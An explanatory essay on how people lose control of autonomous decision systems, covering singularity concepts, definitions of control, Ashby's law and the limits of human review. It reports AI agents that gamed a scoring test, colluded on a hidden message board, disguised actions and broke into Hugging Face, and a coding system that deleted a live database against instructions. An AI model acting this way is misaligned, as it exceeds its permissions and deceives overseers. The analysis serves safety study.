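# Losing human control over autonomous decision systems: how foresight studies treat the "singularity" dilemma

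## Autonomous decision systems, the singularity and foresight

People may lose control of autonomous decision systems once those systems grow too sophisticated for humans to analyse. SCETIST, a Polish project on the future of information technology that ran from 2010 to 2013, classed this loss as one aspect of "singularity", a word that other writers use for a supposed point at which machine intelligence goes beyond human understanding or control. According to *Development prospects of selected information society technologies until 2025*, a summary of the project's methods and results, the Progress & Business Foundation led the project and carried it out with the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and a computer science institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences in Gliwice. The three institutions wanted to advise policymakers and companies on which technologies to develop, and some of those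 choices could make a loss of control more likely than others.

An autonomous decision system chooses and acts without a person approving each decision. (SCETIST's term was "artificial autonomous decision system", or AADS.) In automated trading, for example, a firm builds a program, gives it money and a set of limits, and connects it to an exchange. The program then reads prices and places orders, often faster than anyone could read them. People still choose the strategy and the limits, and they can switch the program off, but they no longer judge individual trades. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already listed credit and financial decisions among the jobs that computers did.

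Teams of AI agents are a newer and messier case. An agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In a large team, some agents plan, others do the work and others check it, and they pass results to one another with no person in between. Unlike a trading program, which repeats one kind of decision, a team of agents makes kinds of decisions that nobody listed beforehand, which is much of the reason it is useful.

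The autonomy of such a group is easy to overrate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describe Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents. It drew public attention in January 2026, until security researchers showed that people were directing much of the activity. The number of agents therefore reveals little about their autonomy, which depends on whether anyone approves the individual decisions.

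The SCETIST claim compares the sophistication of such a system with human analytic capacity, meaning how much information a person or group can process and judge correctly in the time a decision allows. The time limit matters because a supervisor may have only half a second to stop a ruinous trade, even if an auditor with a week might be able to reconstruct exactly why the program made it.

### Three older meanings of "singularity"

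The word "singularity" was in use before SCETIST took it up. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers developed this idea or similar ones in at least three directions.

The British statistician I. J. Good described the singularity without using the word. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He brought up control only as a proviso, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention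 people need make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd, since people would be learning how to oversee the machine from the machine itself. Good also doubted that he could foresee how ultraintelligent machines would design other machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's famous passage on the intelligence explosion without the proviso. He treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity" and distinguishes it from a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

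Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the limits of prediction central to the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls it "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because those who extrapolated most carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". He thought only greater-than-human intelligence could create this barrier, though not necessarily a computer's. Such intelligence might also arise from networks together with their users, or from people closely joined to their machines. He expected ordinary progress, however fast, to produce only a glut of riches.

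Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of very fast technological change driven by exponential growth. He illustrates this growth with a pond on which lily pads double every few days. The owner sees less than one percent of the water covered, leaves for a few weeks, and returns to find the fish dead, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. In *The Six Epochs*, technological growth would stay finite but become so steep that history would seem to break for an unenhanced human. The chapter leaves little room for loss of control, because Kurzweil expects people to gain power over their fates and merge with their technology. It is hard to ask whether humans or machines are in charge if there is no longer a distinction between them.

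Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that these ideas are compatible only in their modest forms. One can consistently believe that change is accelerating, that smarter minds would make the future very strange, and that they might improve themselves. But the strong forms of these ideas contradict each other. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, must deny both that the period is unpredictable and that self-improving machines would depart from the old trend.

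SCETIST's sense is narrower than any of these. In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policymakers on behalf of a London think tank, Eden (2016) identified three elements common to all careful accounts of the singularity: acceleration, a discontinuity in history, and superintelligence. A loss of control in SCETIST's sense requires none of them. Suppose a bank's trading program handles a single market better than its staff can follow, and they can no longer tell when to overrule it. The program does not redesign itself and cannot hold a conversation. Technology elsewhere may not be advancing, and next year's harvest or election is as predictable as before. The bank has still lost control of something that matters to it, for the reason SCETIST gave.

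This sense is also easier to satisfy because it is narrower. Even a sound argument that intelligence explosions are impossible would not solve the bank's problem. Nor do superior machines imply lost control, a point on which the literature is often careless. In *Technological Singularity*, Harillo Pla (2026) first defines the singularity as a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable, and a little later describes it as one in which machines or enhanced humans overtake ordinary humans. These are different events. Harillo Pla also discusses the physicist Max Tegmark's "enslaved god", an AI far above human ability that people nonetheless confine and use. Whether or not anyone could build such an AI, it would have overtaken humans without becoming uncontrollable, so it fits only the later description.

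### The dilemma

Anyone who runs an autonomous decision system faces a tradeoff between control and performance. Handing decisions to the system increases their speed and volume, and sometimes their accuracy, but the operator gives up an understanding of why each decision came out as it did. A trading firm that makes a person approve every order, for example, will know why it holds its positions but will lose many trades to faster rivals.

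The RAND report is itself a small and unusually candid example. Language models wrote most of its prose between October and December 2025. Sarma and colleagues found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and went through dozens of rounds of correction. At the end, each co-author separately reviewed every reference, partly with the help of language models. They believe the method let a small team cover more material in less time, which seems plausible. But they kept control of the text through hours of human work, they still delegated some of the checking, and they expect future versions of the process to automate much of the coordination that people did by hand.

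Competition makes it harder to remain cautious. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers and safely use its results. Vinge rejected both methods. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find "helpful advice" that set it free, and that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine so plainly weaker that rivals would build unrestricted ones. The argument about escape depends on a superhuman mind, so it does not apply to a trading program, because a person can shut it down. But the argument about rivals applies wherever less supervised systems win, as can happen in markets and between armed forces.

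The dilemma assumes that human analytic capacity stays roughly the same while the systems improve. In SCETIST's hopeful scenario, people instead keep up by connecting themselves to pooled expertise through brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer. Vinge had explored the same approach, which he called intelligence amplification. He wrote that he had hoped to find it clearly safer, but was sure only that it deserved consideration and might add to the options.

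### Foresight studies and the limit on prediction

In a foresight study, people systematically examine several possible futures to inform present decisions. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, promoted the practice in Central and Eastern Europe as a tool for strategic decisions and policymaking. Because the aim is to inform decisions rather than to predict the future correctly, such studies contain two kinds of statement that readers tend to confuse.

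A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability attached. "By 2030, programs will place nine in ten orders on this exchange without human approval" is a forecast, and anyone can check it in 2031. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future. It might start with programs placing the same nine in ten orders, then work out who would notice an error, who would pay for it, and which skills the traders would have lost by then. A scenario isn't wrong if that future never arrives, so readers should judge it by whether it is consistent and whether it gives them reason to reconsider some decision.

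Forecasts also have a weakness as guides to action. Sarma and colleagues point out that a minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still does not know whether any particular policy would change that probability. Defence planners work without agreed probabilities. They pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and work out responses while people still disagree about how likely those contingencies are. The RAND team would like to combine the two methods by asking forecasters how a particular investment or treaty would change the expected path. Others can still check whether such a conditional forecast was wrong, but only for the policy that is adopted.

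Many foresight studies, including SCETIST, draw their data from a Delphi survey. The organisers ask a group of experts a question, such as what share of a task machines will perform in 2030. The experts answer separately, and usually anonymously, so that a famous expert does not sway the others. The organisers then send everyone a summary, such as the median and spread of the answers, and the experts can keep or revise their answers in another round. The answers often converge. This may be because the experts have learned from one another or merely because they dislike being outliers, and the final numbers look the same in either case. Persistent disagreement can be more useful than agreement. If half the panel expects ten percent and half expects seventy, the organisers can start to develop two scenarios.

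Scenarios and expert polls are hard to reconcile with Vinge's argument. If human models fail once greater-than-human minds appear, a scenario set after that point is guesswork, and polling a hundred experts instead of one does not help, because none of them can see past that point. Vinge did estimate when it would come, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. SCETIST's scenarios ran to 2030, the end of that range.

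The limit is probably less complete than it sounds. In its strong form, as Yudkowsky explains it, you would have to play chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue to know where Deep Blue would move. A weak player can't foresee any of the moves, but he can forecast with some confidence that he will lose, which may be all he needs to know to decide whether to bet on the game. The limit is also smaller in SCETIST's narrow sense, because people who can no longer follow a system that trades or routes freight lose sight of that system's reasons but still understand most of the rest of the world as well as before.

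The other way around the difficulty is to ask what people can decide before the singularity instead of what will happen after it. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but he added that human beings still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can start an avalanche in one place instead of another. Such decisions include whether to pay for research on tools that help people follow a machine's reasoning, and whether to require banks to employ staff who can still trade by hand. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that officials stop asking when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) will arrive and ask how to prepare for a range of futures.

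The new question still requires some prediction. To choose between actions, a person must believe something about where each would lead, and Vinge conceded that the right choice may not be clear. SCETIST required only fairly modest predictions. Its two main scenarios depend on which technologies mature sooner, the autonomous systems or the tools that would let people keep up with them, and research funding can affect that order. The funding also needs time to work. When the RAND team wrote in early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of the big AI laboratories, thought general AI was one to four years away. If they are right, the team warns, events may overtake much of the preparation it recommends.

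## What control consists of and how it is lost

SCETIST's claim gives one reason why people might lose control of a system but does not explain what control is, and neither does much later writing on AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even works that discuss loss of control at length often do not define control. These works usually treat it as power over the AI, so people lose it when they can no longer constrain the AI. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to do, which power over one thing may not be enough to achieve. For example, a farmer who brings in a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

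One definition of control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is any state of the world, or range of states, that someone wants, and reaching it must depend on someone's actions. People who want the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want, but they don't control the sun. Lottery winners also get what they wanted, but only by luck, which is not reliable. "Plausibly" and "reliably" have no fixed thresholds. An engineer may want a machine to run 95 percent of the time, but someone who wants to paint a good picture has no such number. The definition therefore fits almost any activity, but two people can apply it to the same case and disagree.

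Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an "entity" and the means of reaching them a "system". A bank is an entity, and its traders, programs and exchange connections make up its system. A person can be both an entity and part of another entity's system, like a truck driver who has his own goals but works for a delivery company. An AI can count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

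A claim about lost control is incomplete unless it specifies who lost control and over which goals. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost control of the ship and died. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but reached America alive.

### Four requirements

Control begins with the ability to set goals and to replace them when circumstances change. Most goals serve other goals. A tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or call off the trip, and each change gives up a smaller goal to save a larger one. A tourist who insists on the planned route misses the flight and loses the holiday. An entity can lose this ability completely, like a patient in a coma, or in one area, like a parliament that deadlocks over a single bill. Goals can also drift, as in the research communities Chin and colleagues mention, which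 shifted from seeking good research to seeking many publications. A bank could lose control while its trading program worked perfectly, if the directors could no longer change the program's goals.

The system also needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to see what changed. Each step can fail. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. In 1986 engineers had identified the danger that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway, and the shuttle exploded. An intervention can also come too late or in the wrong place, as when France built the Maginot Line and the German army went around it through Belgium.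 SCETIST's worry is about sensing and deciding, because supervisors who cannot follow a program may not notice that it has gone wrong, or may notice but not know what to change.

A good loop is still useless if the system has too few ways to respond. The need for enough responses is called requisite variety, and it concerns the responses a system will actually use, which may be fewer than those it has. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland needed French and Italian help even though it owned aircraft. Too many demands at once can also overwhelm a system. An office that easily answers one information request may miss every legal deadline when a thousand arrive together.

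Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, at least where the parts' goals affect the whole. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened, and staff allegedly responded by opening fake ones. Parts can also work against each other without disobeying anyone above them, even when they are only simple autonomous decision systems. Two booksellers on Amazon used repricing programs that reacted to each other's prices, and together the programs raised the price of one book above $23 million. No customer could sensibly buy it, so neither the booksellers nor Amazon got what they wanted.

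These requirements overlap, so one accident can involve failures of several. The *Challenger* accident was a failure of variety, because the seals could not cope with a cold morning, and also of alignment, because pressure to fly 24 missions a year conflicted with the goal of flying safely. Chin and colleagues accept both readings and choose between them according to what an investigator wants to prevent. The four requirements are more useful for examining what went wrong in a failure than for classifying failures.

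Keeping a system aligned with its owner's goals can conflict with letting it adapt to circumstances. Strict rules keep a company's drivers aligned with its goals but leave them helpless when a road closes. Drivers with more freedom can find another route, but they can also pursue aims the company dislikes. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci has described a "control paradox", in which people must give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. This softens the dilemma that SCETIST posed. A trading firm that stops approving individual orders has given up control of those orders, but it may still control what it cares about, its profits and its exposure to risk. The loss of control becomes serious if profits or risk exposure start to go wrong and nobody at the firm can correct them.

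### Ashby's law in numbers

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) includes a mathematical version, which in its simplest form reads:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

H stands for entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which of several possibilities will occur. With n equally likely possibilities the entropy is log₂ n bits, so 8 possibilities give 3 bits and 64 give 6. If some possibilities are more likely than others, the entropy is lower. The law sets a minimum on how much outcomes vary when a controller with limited responses faces varied disturbances.

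Suppose a ship's cargo leaves it unbalanced by a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 63, with each value equally likely. The disturbances then have 6 bits of entropy. The crew can add a counterweight of 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 tonnes, which gives them eight responses, or 3 bits. Their best policy is to use the largest counterweight that does not exceed the imbalance. If the ship is 43 tonnes out, they add 40 and leave 3. The remaining imbalance is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, so it has 3 bits of entropy, the minimum the law allows.

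No policy can leave fewer than eight outcomes. The crew has eight counterweights for 64 imbalances, so it must use at least one counterweight for eight or more imbalances. Because that counterweight reduces each of those imbalances by the same amount, at least eight different results remain. To level the ship perfectly every time, the crew would need 64 counterweights.

The argument assumes that the outcome depends only on the disturbance and the response, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Real systems often don't meet the second condition, which makes control easier. A thick-walled house stays at much the same temperature through small changes in the weather, even if nobody touches the heating. If up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the minimum falls by as much as log₂ k bits. If k is 8, the 3 bits in the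 earlier example could fall to zero.

The formula also describes the best case, in which the crew know the exact imbalance and choose the counterweight accordingly. If they picked counterweights at random, they would have just as many responses, but the outcomes would keep at least the full 6 bits of entropy. If the shipping company forbade four of the eight counterweights, the crew's options would drop to 2 bits and they would face at least 16 outcomes, even with all eight still on board.

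The law does not consider whether the outcomes matter. If the ship sails safely with anything up to 10 tonnes of imbalance, all eight outcomes are acceptable and the crew is in control. People overseeing an autonomous decision system therefore need enough responses to keep the results within a range they can accept, but they do not have to match its reasoning step by step. If the system doubles the number of equally likely situations they must deal with, they need twice as many responses, more buffering or lower standards. Outside engineering, hardly anyone can list the disturbances and give them probabilities, so the law is more useful for recognising a shortage of responses than for measuring it.

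### How much must go wrong?

A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control under Chin and colleagues' definition, even if he recovers a second later. Definitions meant for AI policy are usually much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The newer wording is clearer, since the way to regain control may be obvious but ruinous, such as shutting down a country's power grid. The 2026 report expressly excludes the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems. It also concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine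 human control, and largely leaves aside passive loss, in which people gradually come to rely on AI systems too much.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this definition for emergency planning. Governments can plan a response to cases where recovery is extremely costly, but where it is impossible, they can only try to prevent the loss of control. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial loss, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss, in which, for example, many agents interact too fast for anyone to oversee.

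Treating loss of control as a single threshold hides differences of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies scenarios by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It distinguishes three degrees. A "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure based on an American government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.

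The idea of plotting severity and persistence on two axes is better than the resulting graph. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to price. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show harm that is mild but permanent or severe but brief. The least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, so the Deviation region is empty.

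*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries, which models an organisation as a set of controllers and the processes they control. The designers state safety constraints, such as "the program must not alter live data", and control is lost whenever the system operates outside them, even if it does little or no damage. People can contribute by failing to act when they should, acting when they should not, acting at the wrong time, or stopping an action too soon or too late. The system can violate its constraints even when every component works as its designers intended. The paper also reports a disagreement over whether losing control is itself a harm or, as most writers assume, a dangerous state that may lead to harm.

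These approaches classify one small incident differently. An AI coding system wiped a business's live production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues point out that this fits the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people regained control easily. On the Playbook's own scale, it would be a Deviation. For Barrett and colleagues, control was lost because the system broke a constraint, even if a backup restored every record. Under Chin and colleagues' approach, it would also matter what else the business could no longer do. The business lost control of its data for a time, but if it restored the data and went on serving customers, it kept control of the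 goals it needed the data for.

The choice of threshold has practical effects, even though nobody in this comparison disputes the facts. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must report, and they would have to report far more incidents under a low threshold than under a high one. The threshold affects forecasts just as much. An expert could reasonably put the chance of "loss of control by 2030" near certainty under the engineers' definition and at a few percent under the *International AI Safety Report*'s. SCETIST's definition is closer to the engineers' because it also sets no minimum level of harm.

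### Two objections

Lee argued in 2021 that people cannot lose control because they never had it. Chin and colleagues agree that nobody has absolute control. Any goal may fail, any control loop may break down, no one has a response to every disturbance, and anyone who relies on other people gives them some power. But partial control is real, and people can have more or less of it. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock where he wants without directing each sheep. If the dog stops obeying, the shepherd loses control of the flock, even though he never controlled each sheep individually.

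In 2025, Watson and Brezovec took a position similar to Lee's. They argued that political systems and public debate follow their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. They proposed observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control, since a delivery company also controls its drivers through incentives and limits, without driving the vehicles itself. Their answer seems right for companies and governments. Lee's objection is more convincing against the claim that humanity is about to lose control of its future, because it is hard to name many goals that humanity as a whole has set and reliably reached.

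The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned in 2022 whether control is always good. Self-control usually is, but control over other people can amount to slavery, and some kinds of control over AI systems might be wrong too. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues avoid the dispute because their account does not require people to control AI systems, only to keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Their definition also does not imply that whoever is in control deserves to be, so a driver who steals his load counts as being in control even though the company he robs does not.

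This answers Nyholm's objection as far as it concerns definitions, but it leaves the moral question open. If AI systems had interests that mattered morally, people might have to choose between their own goals and those interests, and no definition of control could settle which should come first.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the records of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

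OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software weaknesses, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received these began looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. From the evening of 8 July they shared their efforts on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had taken part by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

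Hugging Face lost exclusive control of some of its own systems for two to three days. The attack began in earnest early on 11 July, agents were running their own code on the company's servers by that afternoon, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Determining how far the intrusion went was outside METR's remit. A customer of the cloud company Modal also lost exclusive use of a rented computing environment, which agents used to access the internet.

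OpenAI lost control of different things, and for longer. It wanted isolated agents and an accurate measurement of what they could do, but got neither from the agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. METR investigated neither claim. If both are right, OpenAI's control was impaired at times over more than six weeks. These failures do not show that the company was unable to stop the tests. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but METR could not establish why, so the halt is only weak evidence that OpenAI was in control.

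Of the four requirements, alignment failed most plainly. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities, while the agents pursued a passing score. The agents' goals were compatible with one another, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This cooperation conflicted with OpenAI's need for them to work separately. Sensing also suffered, since about 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguised actions METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during those days, and the check they were trying hardest to evade did not exist. They disrupted human control without achieving their goal, which supports Chin and colleagues' view that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

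The definitions disagree about this case much as they did about the deleted database. It counts as loss of control under the European code, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, and under Barrett and colleagues' definition, because the agents broke the constraint of isolation (although their detailed analysis leaves out systems of many interacting agents). The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition would exclude the attack on Hugging Face unless regaining control proved extremely costly, and cutting off the agents' access seems to have ended the attack. On the Playbook's scale, the attack is probably a Deviation, but METR gives no damage estimate to check this against. Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidental and adversarial loss fits poorly, because the agents' coordination was unplanned but many of them joined the attack deliberately. He allows for such overlaps,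 but they matter in practice because he recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and planned escalation against adversaries.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". In February, the *International AI Safety Report* had described the evidence for collusion between agents as limited, but five months later hundreds of agents colluded for days. A scale of degrees can register this change by ranking the July 2026 incident as more serious than the deleted database and much less serious than a catastrophe, while a definition of loss of control that starts only where recovery becomes extremely costly would miss it.

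## When a system analyses more than its overseers can

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more messages and files than investigators could comfortably read. METR's investigation covered 70,000 of them, which at one minute each would have taken three people 39 ten-hour days to read. The team had six days. Overseers can fall behind in this way even if no agent disguises anything and every message is in plain English.

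A person who spends five minutes on each insurance claim can read about 100 in a working day. An insurer whose program settles 10,000 claims a day would therefore need about 100 people to read them all. If it bought the program to avoid employing those people and kept only two, they would read about 200 claims a day, or 2 percent.

Review may also take longer than the decision allows. If the program pays or refuses each claim within a minute, reviewers see only decisions that have already taken effect. A wrongly refused repair bill does little harm, because the insurer can apologise and pay next week, but the delay matters a great deal to a customer who needs the money for surgery tomorrow. The insurer could hold back every decision until someone had read it, but then the program could settle claims only as fast as people could read them.

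More staff and more time would solve both problems, but they would not help if the reviewers could not judge the program's reasons. Suppose the program refuses a claim because it shares a combination of 40 details with many fraudulent claims among the millions in its records. A reviewer can confirm each detail, but he has seen perhaps 20,000 claims in his career, and neither he nor 100 of his colleagues could tell whether the combination indicates fraud.

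### What a 2 percent sample catches

Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewers choose their 200 claims at random and recognise every error they see. Each wrong decision has a 2 percent chance of being sampled, so the reviewers catch an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days. Their chance of catching at least one on a given day is about 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, they would have to read more than 2,000 claims a day.

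Growth makes this worse, but the reviewers see no change. If the insurer's business grows tenfold and the error rate stays the same, the program will make 100 errors a day instead of 10, while the two reviewers will still catch 0.2 a day on average.

Sampling is much better at measuring a program's error rate than at stopping its mistakes. If the program makes 10 errors in 10,000 daily decisions, the reviewers find none on 82 percent of days. If it makes 100, they still find none on 13 percent of days, so one day without a detected error proves little. Over 20 working days, they would expect to find 4 errors in the first case and 40 in the second, which is a clear difference, but they would have missed most of the mistakes the program made in that time.

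The reviewers could catch more errors if they knew which decisions to check. If a warning sign made wrong decisions ten times as likely to reach them, they would catch two a day on average and at least one on 89 percent of days. But if the sign is the program's own estimate of its confidence, the errors it makes with high confidence will never reach the reviewers.

### Having a veto and knowing when to use it

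The two reviewers may overturn any decision. This is formal oversight, and a law or a company rule is enough to create it. Oversight is effective only if the reviewers can also tell which decisions to overturn. Both requirements appear in the debate over autonomous weapons. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) draws on that debate to argue for "responsible human oversight" of AI in general. It cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose conditions for meaningful human control include keeping the power to suspend an attack. Sharkey also wanted people to have clear insight into how the system decides.

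Adewumi and colleagues object mainly to full autonomy, in which a system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The insurer's program is far from fully autonomous, since it pursues an objective that people gave it, but its reviewers still can't oversee it well.

A veto can even do harm. Suppose the program is wrong on 1 claim in 1,000, an experienced reviewer is wrong on 1 in 100, and their mistakes are independent. If the reviewer read all 10,000 claims, he would disagree with the program on about 110 of them, and he would be right on about 10 of those and wrong on about 100. If he overruled the program each time, the number of errors would rise from 10 to about 100. A sensible reviewer who knew these figures would stop overruling the program, so his veto would have no effect.

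He might still be useful if he can recognise a particular kind of case that the program handles badly, such as claims from a town that flooded last week, and overrule it only in those cases. He could also use the 110 disagreements as a list of cases to examine more closely, provided that doing so can settle whether he or the program was right.

### People supervising machines

So far the reviewers have paid full attention to every claim in their sample, but real supervisors often rely on the machine instead. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review of research on people working with automated systems, distinguishes two resulting mistakes. In an omission error, the machine fails to flag something and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the machine raises a false alarm or gives bad advice and the person acts on it. Mosier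 and colleagues found both among pilots in a flight simulator who were monitoring several tasks with partly unreliable automation. Overload can't be the whole explanation, because Alberdi and colleagues found omission errors among people whose only task was reading mammograms with a computer's help.

The same kinds of aid improve people's work when the aid is right. When Goh and colleagues asked people to look for knives in images of luggage, those who had a program that circled the knives it detected found more. In a simulated battle run by Rovira and colleagues, participants made better decisions when a program gave them reliable recommendations, but made mistakes when the recommendations were unreliable. The habit of trusting the program must be hard to break, since doing so is correct most of the time.

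Supervising more machines helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots for a search-and-rescue task. People who only directed the exploration, or only watched the screen for targets, achieved more with more robots. Those who did both performed worse with 12 robots than with 8, and everyone's perceived workload rose with the number of robots.

People also lose skills that they stop using, and studies in the review found such losses in fine aircraft control and flight planning. The review mentions Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, after the autopilot malfunctioned and the pilots apparently lost track of the situation. One accident can't show how common the problem is, but an insurer whose staff no longer settle claims themselves should expect those staff's error rate to rise above 1 in 100.

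The work is a narrative review, so it does not pool these experiments into an average effect, and most of the aids were far simpler than current AI. The direction of the results is still worrying for the insurer. If over-reliance made its reviewers overlook half of the errors in front of them, their chance of catching at least one in a day would fall from 18 percent to about 10 percent.

### When checking is easier than producing

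Checking a decision is often easier than making it, which weakens the case against human review, because that case depends on the two being about equally hard. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some patience, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. If checking is easy enough, people can keep control of a system far more capable than they are.

An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate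 maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, said that no human understood the proof yet.

The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after Alpöge released it. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

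Lean relies on a small piece of code called the kernel, which checks whether each step follows from the axioms, regardless of why Claude chose it. Like any software, Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have therefore written the kernel in several programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities ran their checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. This precaution would matter even more with an untrustworthy AI.

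Reviewers could not read all 17 million lines of the proof, but they still had to check that Claude had proved the right thing. The proof would have been worthless if it proved a slightly different statement or assumed the hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and it was only a few lines long, so the reviewers could read it. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

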